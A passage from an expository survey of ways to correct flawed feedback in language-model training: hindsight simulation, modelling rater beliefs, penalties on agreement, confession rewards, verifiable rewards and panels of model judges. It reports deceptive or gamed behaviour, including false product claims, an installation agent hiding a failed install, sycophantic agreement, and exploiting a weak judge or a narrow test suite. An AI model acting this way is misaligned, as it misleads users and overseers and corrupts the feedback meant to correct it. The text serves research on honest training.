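$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the evaluator believes after the conversation and $w$ is what the world model predicts. The assistant's words can change $b$. They can't change $w$, provided that the world model does not read the conversation.

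Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. No television in the shop has 8K, but the assistant falsely says that one does, and she becomes 90% sure of it. Her immediate rating is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, compared with 0 for an honest reply. If she rates the false claim after buying the television and seeing that it lacks 8K, her rating is −1. If she instead sees a simulation of the outcome that wrongly shows a suitable television 20% of the time, her average rating is still −0.6. An honest reply rates higher on average as long as the simulation is wrong less than half the time.

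Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. The language model Llama 3.1 70B served as both the evaluator and the world model, and they collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction, but the real value of customers' decisions fell below zero. Training on hindsight feedback raised both.

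They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two assistants based on Llama 3 8B. Each participant had a requirement to meet and rated the assistant before and after learning whether the purchase met it. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
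|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

All three views predict this success, because the evaluator learned more, misleading claims were no longer rewarded, and the designers asked a better question. But the shoppers received no extra help in checking the assistant before they bought, and they were about equally satisfied with both assistants then. So making the assistant more honest required a training signal that reflected the facts, not better-informed users. The control that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness also supports this conclusion.

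Hindsight misses consequences that stay hidden or appear long after the simulation ends. The world model may also be consistently wrong. The assistant can't cause these errors through persuasion, but it could learn to recommend products that the model rates too highly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages would need more elaborate simulations than a shop does.

### Interpreting ratings in light of the rater's beliefs

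A developer could also use the ratings without correcting the rater's beliefs, by treating them as approval of what she believes happened. If she prefers the installation agent's short log because she thinks the agent stopped after installing the driver, the developer can treat her rating as approval of stopping there, even if the agent actually hid a failed installation.

Lang and colleagues work out how much such ratings can reveal. Recall that the belief matrix $B$ gives the probability of each possible history for each record the rater might see. Her choices depend only on $BG$, the average returns under those beliefs. Adding some $G'$ to the true return $G$ therefore leaves all her choices the same if $BG' = 0$. The feedback determines the return up to a constant and whatever lies in

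$$\ker B \,\cap\, \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. The first set, $\ker B$, contains every change to the returns that her beliefs average out to zero on all records. The second, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains every set of returns that could come from adding up rewards for individual states. If the two sets share only zero, unlimited comparisons identify the true return.

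When the CUDA package installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent used the suffix that discards errors, so the developer can learn only an average value for the two cases from the rater's choices. Suppose she thinks the two cases are equally likely, and the true value of each is 11. Her ratings would be the same if success without the suffix were worth 1 and success with it were worth 21. A system that adopted the second set of values would learn to use the suffix, even if the developer had described the rater's beliefs perfectly.

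Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four cases where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong policy, and it found the best policy in three. Both cases with the NumPy package succeeded, as expected, because no ambiguity remains in them. When CUDA had a 50% chance of installing and the rater was 50% suspicious, the corrected system still hid errors. When the chance was 10% and the rater was 90% suspicious, the system learned to stop after installing the driver, although in theory the ratings did not determine whether it would. Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

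The simulated rater learned nothing in these tests. Her ignorance contributed to the original failures, but so did the designer's mistaken assumption that she had seen everything. This repair therefore favors the specification view more than most do, but it still requires the developer to know what she believes about each record. Small errors in his description of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided her ratings leave no ambiguity about the returns. Otherwise, some of the returns that fit her ratings lead to worse policies than standard RLHF would.

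Lang and Forré use features because nobody could write down a person's probability for every possible history of a computer. Ratings then become equations for how much the rater values each feature. Suppose program A has tidy comments and the rater thinks it is correct, so her rating of 1 is the value of correctness plus the value of tidiness. Program B also has tidy comments, but she can see that it doesn't work, so her rating of 0 is the value of tidiness alone. She therefore values correctness at 1 and tidiness at 0.

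Without program B, the ratings would fit equally well if she cared only about tidy comments. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about different outputs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Even then, the system cannot tell that program A is faulty just from knowing that she values correctness. It also needs its own way to determine which features a program has.

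Nobody has a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré also consider approximate belief models. They show that a belief model with different features can replace the true one if a linear translation connects its features to the rater's and fits her beliefs, and if the replacement leaves no ambiguity of its own. As a starting point for experiments, they propose building such a belief model from the internal features of a large AI model. This would depend on the AI model representing whatever the rater missed, a problem similar to eliciting latent knowledge.

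### Penalizing agreement

The penalty $\lambda$ that Shapira and colleagues propose for agreeing with a user's false belief leaves the raters and their comparisons alone. They choose the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common than it was in the base policy:

$$\lambda^* = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's agreeing replies, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting replies. In the earlier example where strong optimization raised agreement from 30% to 96%, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 30%. The incentive view predicts that removing the reward will remove the increase, and the ignorance view predicts that the inherited errors will remain. Both predictions follow from the mathematics, so a successful correction would not be evidence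 for one view over the other.

The penalty controls how often the system agrees, but not how persuasively. In the earlier example where one agreeing reply in ten was unusually persuasive, a penalty of about 1.76 restores the original 30% rate of agreement at $\beta = 1$. But the persuasive replies grow from 10% to 94% of the agreeing ones, because the penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing reply by the same amount and leaves the gap between the persuasive ones and the rest unchanged. Users would hear agreement no more often than before, but it would usually be harder for them to tell when it was unwarranted.

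A separate penalty for each prompt would require too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Agreement could still increase on some prompts if it fell on others. They did not train a model with their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement when selecting among replies. Detecting agreement is also difficult, because users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

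### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty without making the main reward more accurate. After answering, the model is asked for a report that lists the instructions that applied, whether the answer followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only this report, for completeness and accuracy, and the score does not affect the reward for the main answer. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' comparison with an "anonymous tip line" on which a model can report itself, collect a reward for doing so, and keep the reward it got by misbehaving.

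In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both a model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which looked more accurate to the weak judge but less accurate to a stronger evaluator. Over the same training, the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly every failure to comply. The judge was equally exploitable in both roles, so its weakness can't explain why the answers got worse while the confessions got better. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing invention. This is some of the clearest support for the incentive view, since changing what earned reward reversed the trend without a better judge.

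Rewarding honesty can't get a model to report an error it doesn't recognize. OpenAI tested a version of GPT‑5 Thinking on tasks meant to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. Almost all of these misses came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed.

The 4.4% figure is the share of all cases in which the model both broke its instructions and failed to report it. If the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to report 22% of the violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

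Honesty might stop being the easiest option when a flaw is very subtle. Suppose the judge finds a hidden flaw only 1% of the time, but misunderstands an honest explanation of it 5% of the time and marks the report down. If both penalties are equal, the model scores better by not reporting the flaw. Admitting a few minor flaws could still make the report look complete. A judge that can't check the report then faces the same problem as the people in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, because a model could learn to report only what the judge would have found.

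### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program. The program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, run code on tests, or check each step of a formal proof. Yang and colleagues explain that such verifiable rewards have substantially improved reasoning in mathematics and programming. These rewards are unavailable for much creative writing and many open-ended questions, where several answers may be acceptable.

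The specification view predicts that a better target will improve the system, and a verifiable reward is the best case for it, because flattery and fatigue don't affect a test suite. But people still write the tests or supply the solutions, so the reward can include their mistakes, as it did when the designer automated the rater's two tests of program A.

More tests help, but rare faults can go undetected through many of them. A program that fails on 1% of possible inputs has a 71% chance of passing 34 randomly chosen tests and about a 5% chance of passing 300. Using the same tests as the reward throughout training makes this worse, because training then favors any program that passes, including one written to fit those particular inputs.

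A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so nobody has to judge each proof, but it cannot establish that the conclusion is what the designer meant. Suppose she wants a program to sort lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, and the proof would be valid. She forgot to require the output to contain the same items as the input. This is a specification error, because nobody misjudged the proof.

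### When the judge is a model

Where no exact check exists, developers often replace human raters with language models. A model can read an entire passage that a person has only three minutes to check, and it can judge many more outputs. This removes errors from haste or fatigue, but errors from mistaken beliefs remain if the model shares those beliefs. It may share them, because many models used as raters learned from the same kinds of text and human preferences as the systems they evaluate.

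Carro and colleagues got mixed results with model judges. When they did not instruct the judges to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT‑5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. These judges started out far more accurate than the human ones, so they had less room to improve. But in most settings, debate brought model judges no gain comparable to the one for people.

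Using several judges seems like an obvious remedy. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain when it works. In a simplified version of their account, judge $j$ gives an answer the score

$$\text{score}_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is an error peculiar to that judge. If these errors are independent and average zero, the error in the mean score of $J$ judges has variance

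$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Suppose the error that all judges share and the error specific to each judge both have a variance of 1. A single judge then has an error variance of 2, the average of ten judges has 1.1, and no number of judges can bring it below 1. Averaging ten of these judges therefore reduces error less than averaging two equally noisy judges whose errors are fully independent.

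Developers can't detect the shared error from disagreement among the judges either, because $c$ cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If every judge gives two extra points to answers that repeat a popular myth, the scores look the same as if those answers were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't distinguish these cases using only scores from within the panel. They need outside information about quality, preferably from two sources whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the panel.

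Optimization makes the shared error more harmful. If the errors are normally distributed with variance $v$, the winning answer's average score in best-of-$K$ selection can overstate its quality by up to $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average. With the ten judges above, the limit is about 2.5 points for 16 answers and 4.3 for 4,096. A panel that looks reliable on ordinary outputs may therefore do much worse on outputs optimized to score well.

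Carro and colleagues found that no method of combining model judges significantly improved group accuracy, even with more judges. When similar judges discussed a question, a minority that started with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a wrong minority switched to the right one. More diverse panels showed the reverse pattern. This fits the theory in that variety among judges matters more than their number, although the experiments did not measure shared errors directly.

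Replacing people with models removes some evaluator errors and shifts others elsewhere. If a model judge misses the flaw in program A, the program still earns approval, and the error belongs to the reward model or the designer's choice of judge, even though no person was fooled. Yang and colleagues also warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

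### A sincere mistake and no pressure to please

Errors are hardest to fix by changing incentives when the rater is honestly wrong and the system gains nothing from her approval. For example, if she mistakenly writes that 15% of 80 is 14 in examples for a model to copy, there is no reward for approval to remove.

The table compares this case, where other people or programs have the right answer, with one where everyone and everything involved makes the same mistake. Some repairs would require the designer to start collecting ratings.

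| Repair | She is wrong about 15% of 80 | Everyone shares the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Debate or critique | Can help, because she can check the correction herself | Nobody raises the error |
| Feedback after consequences | Helps if she sees somebody pay the wrong amount | Helps only if reality exposes the error |
| Modeling her beliefs | Helps if the system can work out the right answer | Nobody knows that her belief is false |
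| Agreement penalty | Does nothing, because no user has stated a false belief | Does nothing |
| Confession | Does nothing if the model also believes the answer is 14 | Does nothing |
| Verifiable reward | A calculator settles the question | The answer key contains the error |
| Model judge | Helps if the judge gets the sum right | The judge approves the error |

People's mistakes are harder to correct on questions they can't settle by calculation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID‑19. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy in both groups, but it helped most when people's views already matched the scientific consensus. For skeptics, it mainly reduced overconfidence. Carro and colleagues also found that judges who were less confident at the start gained more from debate, so a rater who is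 sure of her mistake may gain least. An AI adviser that is usually right does not solve this either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that it was difficult to give useful help to people who already had such a system's answers.

If the model has instead learned from other sources that the answer is 12, and has no pressure to please the rater, it can say so. She will think it is wrong, and if the developer trains on her correction, answering 14 will start to earn more reward than answering 12. Her sincere mistake will then have created training pressure to agree with her, though nobody intended to reward agreement. To prevent this, the developer would have to check her correction against something that doesn't depend on her belief before training on it. A calculator is enough to check a percentage, but none of these repairs provides a check for questions that no available expert, test or experiment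 can settle.
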